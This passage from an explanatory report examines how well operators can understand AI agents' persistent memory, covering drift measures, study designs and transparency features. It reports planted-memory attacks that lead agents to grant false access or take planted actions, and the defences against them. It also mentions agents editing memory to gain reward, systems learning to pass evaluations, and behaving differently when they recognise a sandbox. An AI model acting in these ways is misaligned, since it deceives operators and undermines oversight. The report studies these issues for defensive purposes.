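For Tallam, the danger sign is D growing much faster than D_obs. A test at a single date would miss this. Tallam also recommends reviewing an agent at the pace of its deepest changing layer.

Nobody can yet calculate D for a real agent, because the framework doesn't specify how to measure distance within each layer or how to choose the weights. The distance between two memory stores could be the number of changed entries, the change in their meaning or the change in the behaviour they cause, and each would give a different D. Rewording every entry would produce a large drift by the first definition and perhaps none by the third. Since D and D_obs may also use different units, subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning, and researchers could compare only their rates of growth.

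The 0.68 from Tallam's experiment is an estimate of a related quantity, the hysteresis ratio. This ratio is the drift that remains after the upper layers are restored, divided by the drift before restoration. The estimate is based on a judge's ratings of style, not on a full calculation of D.

A second formula scores how hard each layer is to govern:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how fast the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how well people can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1. The constant ε, set at 0.05, prevents division by zero.

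| Layer | Rate of change μ | Effect on behaviour c | Reversibility r | Observability o | Governance load g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Changes to weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

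Tallam describes these numbers as illustrative, and the ranking depends on them. If the observability of the weights were 0.30 instead of 0.15, their load would fall to 0.51 and memory would become the hardest layer to govern. In a product whose weights do not change in use, the last row does not apply and memory accounts for 78% of the total load.

Measured coverage could replace the guess for the observability of memory. For the operator in the earlier example, simple coverage of 75% gives memory a load of 0.46 and weighted coverage of 40% gives 0.81, so switching from simple to weighted coverage nearly doubles the load. Because the formula multiplies its terms, the load would be zero if the operator could reverse every change to memory perfectly (r = 1), even if nobody ever looked at the store. That would ignore any harm done before someone noticed a reason to reverse the change.

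Drift also doesn't account for how much the operator actually inspects. D_obs covers what an operator could see, so it is the same for one who reads every change and one who never logs in. It measures how open the system is, which limits how much the operator can learn from inspection alone.

### A case where the four disagree

| Measure | Question it answers | What it requires | What it can miss | Origin |
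|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the operator know what the store contains? | A test with real and false entries | Whether the operator understands an entry's effect | Proposal based on recognition tests |
| Influence | Which entries change what the system does? | Many repeated runs with entries removed | What the operator knows, and, in simple tests, entries that duplicate each other | Published, including Yang, Yan and colleagues and *MeClear* |
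| Prediction gap | How much better could someone with the full store forecast the system? | Forecasts from operators and a reference forecaster | Stored material that never affects behaviour | Proposal based on conditional mutual information |
| Drift | Is the system changing faster than its visible parts? | A distance for every layer at two dates | Whether anyone looked at the visible changes | Published by Tallam, but without a working method for D |

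For example, a bakery might use an agent to order flour every week from one of two mills. In January the agent's memory has 100 entries, and the owner knows 90 of them. The agent then reorganises its memory several times, rewording 80 entries, and sends the owner a log of every change. The owner reads the log and by June knows 95 of the 100 entries.

Two of those entries, a note and a line in a summary, record that Hill Mill delivered during a strike. Because of them, the agent now often orders from Hill Mill even when the other mill is cheaper. The owner knows about both entries but regards them as just a record of past events, and still expects the agent to choose the cheaper mill. The probability the owner assigns to the mill the agent chooses has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, while a copy of the agent assigns it 0.9.

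Coverage has improved from 90% to 95%. Leave-one-out gives both strike entries an influence of zero because either one alone is enough to produce the orders. Total drift is large if it counts reworded entries, but observable drift is just as large because the log contains every change. Only the prediction gap has worsened, from 0.17 to 0.58 bits. Better weights would not make coverage show the problem, because the owner knows the two entries that matter but has misjudged what they do. The forecasts show that something is wrong but not why. To find the cause, the owner would have to remove both entries together and see whether the agent went back to the cheaper mill.

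Suppose the agent has also stored a note about an employee's illness, which came from a forwarded email and has never affected an order. The owner doesn't know about it. The note has no influence and adds nothing to the prediction gap, and if it was stored before January, it doesn't count as drift. It lowers only one of the four quantities, unweighted coverage, and only by one percentage point, although the employee might consider it the most important entry in the agent's memory.

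## How a study over time would be run

A good study would follow many operators over the same period, some using an agent with memory and some using the same agent without it. The bakery owner's prediction gap rose from 0.17 to 0.58 bits between January and June, but without such a comparison we can't tell whether memory caused the rise. The owner might have grown careless about forecasting, the developer might have changed the model, or June's orders might have been harder to predict. A single measurement in June would be even less useful, since the gap might have been that wide all along.

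### Three groups and four test dates

Suppose researchers recruit small businesses that are new to a particular agent and assign them at random to three groups:

- Memory off: the agent keeps nothing from one session to the next.
- Memory on: the agent has persistent memory, and the operator can open the store at any time but doesn't have to.
- Memory on with review: the agent has the same memory, and the operator spends 15 minutes a week reading new and changed entries.

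The tests take place before the first session and after 10, 30 and 90 sessions. On each date:

1. The researchers freeze a copy of the store, so that later sessions cannot change it.
2. The operator assigns probabilities to the agent's possible actions on 30 tasks, first with the store closed and then after ten minutes with it open.
3. Copies of the agent carry out each task 50 times with the frozen store to provide the reference forecast, and the researchers score the forecasts against one further run.
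4. Operators whose agents have memory take the recognition test for coverage.

The forecasts have to come before the agent acts, because people who already know an outcome tend to overestimate how well they would have predicted it. The recognition test comes last because it shows the operator real entries, which could improve the forecasts.

A frozen store also lets researchers separate old memories from recent ones. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI mental health support, froze an assistant's memory after 15 of 30 sessions with a simulated person. It then compared the assistant's later recommendations with both the frozen memory and the current one.

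Two test dates would be too few. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* compared an agent using Mem0 with the same agent after a reset. With memory, the agent scored 7.1 percentage points higher after 64 training conversations, but 10.4 points lower after 128 and 13.9 lower after 256. Researchers who stopped at 64 would have concluded that memory improved performance. The scores don't measure what an operator knows about the agent, but that knowledge could also rise and then fall. The survey recommends recording what happens between tests, including new entries, conflicts, feedback and changes to tools. This record would help explain such a reversal.

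The number of operators needed depends on how much the change in the gap varies among them. If its standard deviation is 0.6 bits within each group, researchers need about 43 operators per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.42 bits between two groups, and about 172 per group for a difference of 0.21 bits.

### Why one group has no memory

The table shows one possible result, with invented numbers. All three groups start with the same gap because no agent has stored anything yet.

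| Group | Gap before the first session (bits) | Gap after 90 sessions (bits) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Memory on | 0.09 | 0.51 | +0.42 |
| Memory on with review | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.21 |

With memory off, the agent has stored nothing, so the gap measures only how much worse operators are than a copy of the agent at predicting what it does. This gap stays at 0.09 bits, so 90 sessions of use have made operators neither better nor worse at forecasting in general. The rise of 0.42 bits in the memory-on group is therefore not due to a change in operators' general forecasting skill. If the reference forecaster gives the agent's action a probability of 0.9 throughout, operators in that group went from giving it about 0.85 to about 0.63.

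The calculation subtracts one change from the other:

effect of memory = change with memory on − change with memory off

If the gap had also risen by 0.30 bits with memory off, memory would account for only 0.12 of the 0.42-bit rise with memory on. If practice had instead reduced the gap with memory off from 0.09 to 0.04 bits, the effect of memory would be 0.47 bits, because it would include the 0.05-bit improvement that operators missed with memory on.

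Even a clear effect would not prove that the contents of the store were responsible, because operators might pay less attention to an agent that no longer needs repeated instructions. The review group helps narrow down the cause. If weekly reading halves the rise, as in the table, unread entries probably cause much of it. If reading makes no difference, a more likely explanation is that operators cannot tell what the entries do.

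*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the closest published study, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot kept no information between sessions. For the second, it received summaries of earlier sessions, and for the third, a profile based on a survey. Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and useful. Memory made no significant difference to any of these trends, so without the no-memory group, researchers might have credited memory with an effect of ordinary use.

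The number of personal disclosures per conversation grew faster with memory than without it. Participants' own ratings of how much they disclosed did not differ, so researchers who relied on those ratings would have missed the effect.

On the first day of the study, the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, yet participants in that group reported being less inclined to take their chatbot's advice than those in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may be because only the personalised chatbots were instructed to tailor their answers. A study of transparency should give its agents identical instructions wherever possible.

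Some effects may come from having any earlier text at all, as with the artificial conversations that Jain and colleagues used. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether assistants leave out important information after a user makes a passing personal remark in an earlier chat. Gemini left it out in 16% of cases with no earlier chat and in 27% after an earlier chat without the remark. Adding the remark raised the rate by about three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A placebo store, filled with equally long notes about someone else, would let researchers separately measure the effect of having any earlier text.

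### Longer studies with other aims

Two other studies lasted longer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the model could use the participant's earlier chats and others could not, which is the right kind of comparison for a study of memory. This made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. However, the trial measured attitudes, attachment and wellbeing rather than transparency to operators.

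*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed 40 people who talked to an AI diary companion for four months, in 1,872 sessions. Each session used one of seven forms of memory, chosen at random. All seven included a summary of earlier conversations, so no condition was without memory. Because each person switched conditions between sessions, the study could not show how anyone's understanding developed under a single condition.

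None of the three studies asked people to predict the system's behaviour before it answered or tested what they knew about its memory. Adding such predictions to Kirk and colleagues' design would answer much of the question for personal assistants. Workplace agents would still need their own study, since a four-week chat is very different from six months of handling orders and permissions.

### Other reasons the gap might change

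Operators forget, which can widen the gap even if the system writes nothing new. To measure this effect, researchers could ask some operators to stop using the agent for a month while its store stays frozen, then test them again. If the gap widens during the break, new entries cannot be the cause. Kirk and colleagues did something similar with a separate group of 1,506 people, who used the AI once and answered questions a month later. Researchers could also compare forecasts made with the store closed and open to see whether a quick look restores what the operator has forgotten.

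The developer may change the model during the study, even if its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies that found substantial changes in deployed systems, often without notice to users. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports shifts of more than 10 percentage points within days in a version that was supposed to be fixed.

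The safest way to keep the model from changing during the study is to run one with openly available weights on the researchers' own computers. If the study has to use a commercial model, researchers can give it the same questions with an empty memory store on every test date. They can also run the sixth month's model with a frozen copy of the first month's store. If the old store now produces different behaviour, the model or the software around it has changed. The study needs this check even if it includes a group with memory turned off, because an update could change how the model uses memory without affecting an agent that has none.

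Some difference between runs is normal. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that two earlier models' answers differed between runs 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) recommends recording the date of each test and the answers to a fixed set of questions, not just the model's name. Researchers should also save every raw answer. When *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) revisited the fifteen models named in its original study, the provider had withdrawn ten, and part of the analysis was possible only because outputs had been saved.

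The agent's work may also get harder. An operator who trusts an agent with invoices in March may let it negotiate with suppliers by June, and negotiations are harder to predict. The 30 test tasks should therefore stay at the same difficulty, whatever new work the operator gives the agent. Researchers can write several versions of each task, check with people outside the study that the versions are equally hard, and vary which version each operator sees first.

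Answering questions about stored entries may prompt operators to read their memory page, which would make the gap narrower than in ordinary use. To measure this effect, researchers could give some operators all four tests and others only the last one. They could also describe the study as research on working with agents, without mentioning memory. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) waited until the end to ask participants for permission to collect their conversations, because knowing that someone would read them might have changed how people used the chatbot. Researchers could wait until the end to ask for records of visits to the memory page too.

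The system may store the tests in its memory. In *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, Mem0's default settings let it keep writing to memory during the tests, which produced small differences even before any training. Oxford AIGI describes a more serious problem for systems that update their weights, which could learn to pass evaluations if the evaluations never stop. For an external store, a simple remedy is to run the tests on copies that cannot write to the operator's store, then delete the copies. Operators also remember tests, so they should not learn the results until the study ends.

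Finally, some people will drop out. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, 108 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session did not finish, and the rate was similar in every group. If confused operators drop out more often when memory is on, the gap will look smaller than it is. Researchers should compare the early forecasts of people who left with the early forecasts of people who stayed.

### Generating many possible histories

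A study with people records only one history for each operator. The same agent might have developed differently with another operator, or with the same operator and a different first week. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose to evaluate trajectories, the paths a system's behaviour can take as it learns. They want to know which kinds of behaviour a system can reach, how likely each is, and where a particular deployed system is heading.

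One proposal for exploring the possible paths is to use sandboxes, controlled environments where many copies of a system go through long histories in parallel. Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, have simulated users react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. *Keep It InMind* (2026) uses a small scripted history: it inserts a personal fact into a fixed series of 47 conversations, and the system has to retain the fact through 38 further sessions before the test. In a sandbox, evaluators would pause learning at regular intervals, measure the system's abilities and tendencies, and then let it continue.

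The results would serve as training data for predictive monitors. A monitor takes the system's current state and some upcoming inputs, and forecasts how the system will behave after it has learned from them. It should also warn when the system becomes harder to predict. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained models to predict, from one example of another model's reasoning, whether that model would be consistent when run again and how sensitive it would be to changes in the question. This is easier than predicting how months of experience will change a system.

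A monitor of this kind could improve the study of operators by providing the reference for forecasts a month ahead, since a frozen copy won't contain what the agent stores in that time.

Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that such forecasts may be impossible for some systems. One obstacle is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies of an agent start with a difference of δ₀, then after t sessions the difference is roughly

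δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

where λ is positive in a chaotic system. Suppose the difference doubles every five sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would then extend a useful forecast by only about 17 sessions. Nobody has established that memory systems behave this way, but it is plausible. One oddly worded entry could change which notes the agent retrieves, and so what it writes next.

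Chaos would also complicate the prediction gap. If nobody can forecast an agent's behaviour three months ahead, the reference forecaster will do as badly as the operator and the gap will be close to zero. Researchers should therefore report the operator's own loss alongside the gap.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and its starting point decides which one it settles into. Stored material can reinforce itself. For example, an agent that has noted a preference for one supplier orders from it more often, and so collects more favourable notes about it. Simulated histories could all lead to a harmless pattern while some real ones lead to a harmful one. Even if 300 simulated histories end well and resemble real use, up to about 1% of real histories could still end badly, or 10,000 people in a product with a million users. A system that recognises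 the sandbox may also behave differently there.

Pacchiardi and colleagues address the objection that no general-purpose learning system can avoid these obstacles. They reply that only evidence can settle the matter, and that evaluators should start collecting it from today's systems.

### What simulated users can replace

Simulated users can supply the agent's experience. They can produce a year of conversations in a short time, repeat one history with a single sentence changed, and try dangerous requests without harming a real business. Researchers could use them to measure how fast a memory store grows, or how often two copies of an agent develop differently.

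Simulated users, however, produce tidier histories than real users do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and gave complete information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas a person would have objected. An agent that learned from simulators would probably store fewer corrections and contradictions than one that worked with people.

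The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a study that relies on simulated users could misjudge how memory develops for those groups.

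Simulation is least useful for measuring the operator's knowledge. A language model can play an operator who reads half the entries and forgets a third of them, but the researchers would have chosen those fractions, so the resulting gap would only reflect their assumptions. People have to make the forecasts and take the recognition tests, even if simulated users produced the agent's history.

### When the memory page becomes the target

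If customers or regulators judged systems by how well operators knew the visible memory page, developers would have a reason to make that page short and easy to learn. A developer could show 20 simple facts there and leave everything else to searches of old chats or to a profile stored as numbers. Coverage of the page might rise from 75% to 100% while most of memory's influence came from material the page did not show. Tallam warned of this danger, which is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

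The page can also differ from what the model uses even when no one is trying to improve a score. In the diary study by Sumida and colleagues, users could read daily and monthly summaries before each session, but the model received a different summary, so a user who memorized the page would have learned text the model never read. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) describes a case in which an entry stays on the page but the system no longer uses it, and the user never sees the answer the system would have given with it.

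Researchers can check how much of memory's influence the page accounts for by running three copies of the agent: one with the full memory, one with only what the page shows, and one with no memory. Suppose the full copy gives the agent's real actions a probability of 0.9, the page-only copy gives them 0.6, and the no-memory copy gives them 0.5. The full memory then adds log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and the page alone adds log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.26 bits. The page therefore contains only 31% of memory's predictive value, however well the operator knows it.

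The prediction gap is harder to manipulate, but a developer could still reduce it without making anyone better informed. The developer could have the agent ignore its memory during tests, which would make it easy to predict there. The developer could also leave part of the memory store out of the copy used as the reference forecaster, which would make the operator look better by comparison. People independent of the developer should therefore choose the tasks, keep them secret until the test, and run the copies with everything the deployed agent can use. They should also report how well the agent does its work, because an agent that never uses its memory would have a small gap but little value to its operator.

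## Designs that keep memory open to its operator

An operator could narrow the gap by switching memory off, but few would want to. In Anthropic's announcement of built-in memory for its agents, its customer Rakuten, an online retailer, reports 97% fewer first-pass errors. Anthropic is selling the feature and the announcement doesn't describe the test, but the figure suggests how much operators think they would lose without memory.

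The designs below keep memory and are meant to make it easier to understand. Researchers have tested some of them, including source labels, lineage tracking and a tool that rewrites users' messages. Review before consolidation, expiry dates and re-testing are so far supported only by argument. The tests measured blocked attacks, withheld information or wrong decisions, but did not measure what an operator knew.

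### Memory that people can read and change

DeChant proposes four principles for agents that remember events:

- People can interpret the memories.
- Users can add and delete memories.
- Users can detach the memories from the rest of the system.
- The agent cannot edit its own memories.

People can interpret a memory directly, by reading text or watching a video, or indirectly, through a summary or answers to their questions. DeChant expects full records will often be too large to use, and suggests training systems to write summaries that report only actions that might be dangerous. The operator then has to trust the summariser. A plain-text store avoids this if it is short enough to read, and it also lets an operator date, label or delete individual sentences.

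Adding memories can be as useful as deleting them. DeChant suggests giving an agent records of bad episodes as warnings. A company could, for example, add an account of a fraudulent invoice that another agent paid. Operators can reliably delete only the copies of a memory that the system has recorded, as the experiments with planted codes showed.

DeChant argues for detachable memory because information is hard to remove from a model's weights. A separate store also lets an operator run the same agent without its memory. Pan, Huang and Yang (2026) go further in *Memory as Asset* and propose that users hold their own memories and decide which agents may use them. A user would then have the whole store, including anything a company's settings page leaves out. The paper is an early draft that doesn't test the proposal, and a company could still log what it receives.

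The fourth principle conflicts with most current products, in which the model writes and edits its own memory. DeChant worries that an agent rewarded for results it reports from memory could earn more reward by changing the memory than by doing better work. But a strict ban on edits would leave outdated facts in place, and in one test an agent that only added entries did worse than an agent with no memory.

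One compromise lets the agent change its notes but not their history. According to *Claude Managed Agents*, a third-party guide to Anthropic's platform, the agent edits memory with ordinary file tools, and every change creates a version that nobody can alter. If the agent rewrote an embarrassing note, the old text would remain. This preserves the evidence, but a bad edit can still affect the agent's behaviour because the agent acts on the latest version. Keeping old versions also doesn't correct a note that was false from the start.

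### Notices, warnings and reviews

An assistant can tell its user each time it saves something, as ChatGPT's original memory did. These notices are easy to produce, but they take up the user's attention, and people who had received them could still be surprised by what the assistant had saved.

The closest evidence on notice fatigue concerns requests to approve an agent's actions. According to a companion report on managing agent risks in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests begin to approve them without looking, as a serious weakness. The report also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These users may be shifting their attention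 to where they think it matters rather than withdrawing it. Notices about memory could work differently, since they usually don't stop the agent or require a decision.

A system could send fewer notices and choose them better. Suppose an agent writes 280 entries a week, two of which need correcting. If every entry triggers a notice, only one notice in 140 matters. A filter that passes on 90% of the entries that need correcting and 10% of the rest would send about 30 notices a week, and one in 16 would matter, but it would miss one in ten of the entries that need correcting. Good candidates for a notice are general rules, inferences about the user, and anything from a web page or an email, because operators are least likely to expect these entries or foresee their effects.

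Dash and colleagues' tool, Attribution Shield, warns the user before the assistant receives the message. It predicts what ChatGPT might store and suggests wording that does not tie a sensitive subject to the user. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. Dash and colleagues report that over 94% of the reformulated queries prevented sensitive attribution while keeping the query's intent, which they measured by semantic similarity.

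Average similarity between the new wording and the user's own was modest, ranging from 0.38 to 0.59 (1 is a perfect match) depending on the model and how the researchers had prepared it. Some loss is unavoidable because removing personal information changes what a message means. Removing it can also make the answer worse. One message in the study describes a woman's weight, symptoms and high result on a blood-sugar test. A general question about diabetes would protect her privacy, but the assistant would need those details to give her a useful reply. She could decline the new wording for that message and accept it for others.

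The tool might also interrupt people too often. During data preparation, GPT-4o reworded at least 12,784 of 22,971 messages (56%). The messages all came from conversations in which ChatGPT had saved something, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. But warnings on even a quarter of messages would soon annoy people.

Consolidation lets the operator inspect many changes at once. Anthropic's dreaming feature can wait for approval before applying a rewritten memory store, but Anthropic's announcement includes no test results on how many errors reviewers catch. Researchers could measure this by planting ten false changes among the real ones. Reviewers would need to see the old entries beside the new ones and a list of everything consolidation removed, because otherwise they would have no way to notice a missing instruction.

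Waiting for review can also delay useful improvements. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, found in its own tests that agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. A firm that took two weeks to approve each new store would put off part of that benefit, and its reviewer might still approve the store without reading it. A more practical policy would let the job merge duplicates freely but require approval before it deletes an instruction or adds a general rule.

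### Records of where an entry came from

To trace an influence, an operator needs to know which entries reached the model and where those entries came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record agents' work, covers the second need. It recommends attaching to each entry its source, time, author and supporting evidence, along with how the system transformed it, how confident the system was and any later changes. The record should also separate what the agent observed from what it inferred. The system has to collect this information when it writes the entry, because a later investigator may have only the entry's text.

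An entry about a preferred date format would link to the three corrections it was based on, so the operator could see that the user had never stated a general preference. Storing these details takes extra space, but the main drawback is the time someone spends reading them.

Source labels help people more than they help the agent. *Manufactured Confidence* tested such labels with an agent that granted access to company systems. When the agent's memory falsely stated as fact that an employee was an administrator, all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. Attributing the claim to a user ("a user states") made almost no difference to four of the models but lowered the rate to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

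An operator who saw that label might reasonably expect the agent to be cautious. With most of these models they would be wrong, so an accurate label could make the operator's forecasts worse.

The wording of the memory had a much larger effect. When it described Alice as "probably" an administrator, wrong grants fell to between 0% and 40%. This is a good reason to store a doubtful remark in its original words, so that both the operator and the agent can see that it is doubtful. Doing so doesn't protect against an attacker, who can state a falsehood confidently.

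Other labels had mixed results. In a related test, marking the memory as unverified cut wrong grants from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5. Telling the agents to distrust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but the agents then referred every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. Giving the agents a reliable staff directory to consult worked best, and the three models tested then made every decision correctly. For important decisions, an operator may gain more from giving the agent a reliable source to check than from labelling its memory.

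### Logs and rollback

An audit log records how the store changed. In Claude Managed Agents, the log shows which agent and session each memory came from, and the operator can return to an earlier version. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, the system also records who performed each operation, and operators can list and open old versions and redact their contents.

Old versions show what the agent's memory contained when it acted. But the third-party guide gives a retention period of 30 days, with recent versions kept longer, so the version behind a decision made in June may be gone by November. Regular exports would solve this, but they would also create more copies to protect and to search when someone asks for a deletion.

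Rollback restores text but does not undo the agent's actions. If a false note led the agent to order flour from the wrong mill, the flour will still arrive after the operator restores the old note. Other notes that drew on the false one may also remain in another store. Ding and colleagues therefore count a memory as recoverable only if the operator can also repair the entries derived from it and the decisions it affected. They call rollback "the rarest capability" in the life of an agent's memory, and find that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it.

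### Following an entry's ancestors

Lineage systems link each entry to the material the agent used to write it. The best-tested example, *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), is a defence against planted memories. It signs every entry so that the software can reject forged ones, and it adds each entry's digital fingerprint to a log. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log but leaves the original fingerprint, so nobody can quietly remove the evidence that the entry existed.

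The system also records which earlier material was in the model's input when it wrote the entry. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the parent contributed. Entries have a distrust level from 0, for trusted material, to 3, for outside sources such as web pages. The new entry takes the highest level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

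distrust(c) = max { distrust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

If an agent summarises a supplier's web page and later turns the summary into a note about payments, the note keeps the web page's label. The agent can still use the note to answer questions, but if it tries to send money based on the note, the software blocks the payment or asks the user.

Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of planted memory with a scripted agent. All three attacks succeeded without a defence, signatures alone stopped one, and the full system stopped all three. Because the script fixed the agent's behaviour, these results mainly confirm that the rules work as designed. In a small test with a real model, GPT-5.3-Codex took the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with it, though the true rate with protection could be as high as 16%.

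Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, which is negligible beside a call to a language model. Blocking legitimate work is a more important drawback. Like MemLineage, a cruder defence that withheld memory altogether stopped every attack, but it completed none of four legitimate tasks, while MemLineage completed all four. In 13 further cases, the input mixed trusted and untrusted material. Refusing whenever anything untrusted was present allowed none of these, while checking the source of each detail, such as the recipient of a payment, allowed nine.

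The protection fails when a link is missing or too weak. If the agent writes a note without recording the web page behind it, the system treats the note as trusted. For weak links, suppose the first weight is 0.9 and each later weight is 30% lower than the one before. The fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the warning label disappears at the fifth step. Under Ouyang and Hou's stricter setting, the system refuses sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded parent, but it also blocks a simple reminder that the user wrote directly.

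These results all measure security. An operator could use the same links to find out that a confident note about a supplier came from the supplier's own advertising, which the operator could not tell from the note's text. The study does not show how often operators would check the links, or whether they could follow a chain of five entries.

### Answers that show which memories they used

An assistant can list the stored entries behind an answer, as ChatGPT does with its sources. For the list to be faithful, removing the listed entries should change the answer and removing the others should not. A list of whatever the system retrieved does not meet this standard, because the system can retrieve an entry and then ignore it, as happened with the allergies.

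Tests of two recent systems do not settle the question of faithfulness. *MemLens* (2026) describes an interface that shows how a study assistant values, stores and uses its memories. Its developers demonstrated it with more than 2,000 conversations from simulated students. That demonstration cannot establish whether a person would understand the display or whether the display is accurate.

*MEMOIR* (2026) scores each retrieved memory for its contribution to an answer. Over 1,905 questions, the scores correlated with whether the system had retrieved the right evidence, at 0.447 for a method that compares words and 0.493 for a slower counterfactual method. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and neither shows whether the system used the evidence it retrieved. The counterfactual method took 67 milliseconds, ten times as long as comparing words but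 still quick enough to run with every answer.

Software outside the model should record which memories it retrieves for the model. Asking the model which ones it used would be easier but unreliable. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that when a model's input combines several sources, the model cannot reliably tell which source a piece of content came from. An accurate display would also distinguish "the model had this entry" from "removing this entry changed the answer", and show the second only when someone had tested the model without the entry.

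### Memory that makes behaviour easier to predict

An expiry date would help with entries that were once true. In another test from *Manufactured Confidence*, Alice really had been an administrator, but lost that role in a session the agent never saw. Two commercial memory products kept the old fact without marking it as out of date, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other. When the products had processed a conversation containing the correction, the agent wrongly granted no requests. The experiment shows that age matters, but it did not test expiry dates.

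Choosing the date is difficult. If a fact has a 5% chance of becoming false each month, it has about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of still being true after six months. Deleting all such facts at six months would remove nearly three true entries for every false one, and losing a true entry about an allergy could be dangerous. It might be better to ask the operator whether an entry still holds, after a short period for travel plans and access rights and a long one for allergies. Such a question would have helped Illingworth with the rule that admitted only peer-reviewed work. But each question adds another notice, so the periods should depend on how much harm an outdated entry could do.

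Limiting the store's size would keep it readable. Existing limits suit the machine better than the reader. An agent on Anthropic's platform can use eight stores in a session, and each can hold far more than a person could check. An operator who reads 1,200 characters a minute and has 30 minutes would need a limit of about 36,000 characters. That is a little less than Fable 5 wrote while playing *Pokémon*, so a capable model can work with a store of roughly that size in at least one setting.

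A strict limit on memory size might lead the model to write in abbreviations or drop the reasons behind its rules. The operator could keep sources and reasons in a linked record that does not count towards the limit. A small memory store would still be misleading if the agent could also search a large archive of old conversations, so the limit should cover everything the agent can retrieve, or the design should at least make the archive's size obvious.

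Separate stores reduce the number of memories that can affect a task. i-SCOOP's *claude managed agents memory* describes keeping company standards in a read-only store and giving each user, team or project its own store. Separation also leaves fewer ways for memories to combine unexpectedly. If the agent opens one store at a time, splitting 180 entries into six stores of 30 cuts the number of possible pairs from 16,110 to 2,610.

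The Singapore traveller could keep holiday and work memories apart, so that a taste for quiet dinners would not affect plans for a team party. But separation can also hide facts the assistant needs, such as an allergy recorded in a personal store that should still apply when it orders lunch at work. A small shared store for such facts would solve this, as long as someone decides what belongs there. Counting pairs also does not identify which ones are harmful, so the benefit needs to be tested on real tasks.

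An operator can check behaviour directly by re-testing after a large change to memory. Since a dream leaves the old store intact, the operator could run the same tasks with both versions and compare the results before switching. Running each of 20 tasks 33 times with each store would take 1,320 runs. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about one of the 20 tasks would appear to change even if nothing had. The operator could repeat any task that appeared to change before investigating it.

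A fixed set of tasks will miss behaviour it does not cover, so it should include rare, risky decisions as well as common requests, and the operator should replace some tasks over time. Re-testing every night would be excessive for a recipe assistant but could be worthwhile for an agent that pays suppliers under rules that a dream has rewritten.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

The Singapore companion report treats auditability and legibility as separate principles. Auditability means authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Developers should log the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including how retrieved information influenced its decisions. They should also let users inspect what the agent did for them. The organisation running the agent should protect the logs from tampering.

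A record is legible if people can understand it. Casper and Mindermann ask developers to explain plans, tool choices and intermediate steps instead of providing an opaque list of actions. Organisations should also decide which important choices the system must point out as they happen. In the bakery example, a log line naming the two strike entries might be enough to reconstruct what the agent had read, but a legible explanation would tell the owner that those entries led the agent to choose Hill Mill. The report also warns that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, so developers cannot just copy that reasoning as the explanation.

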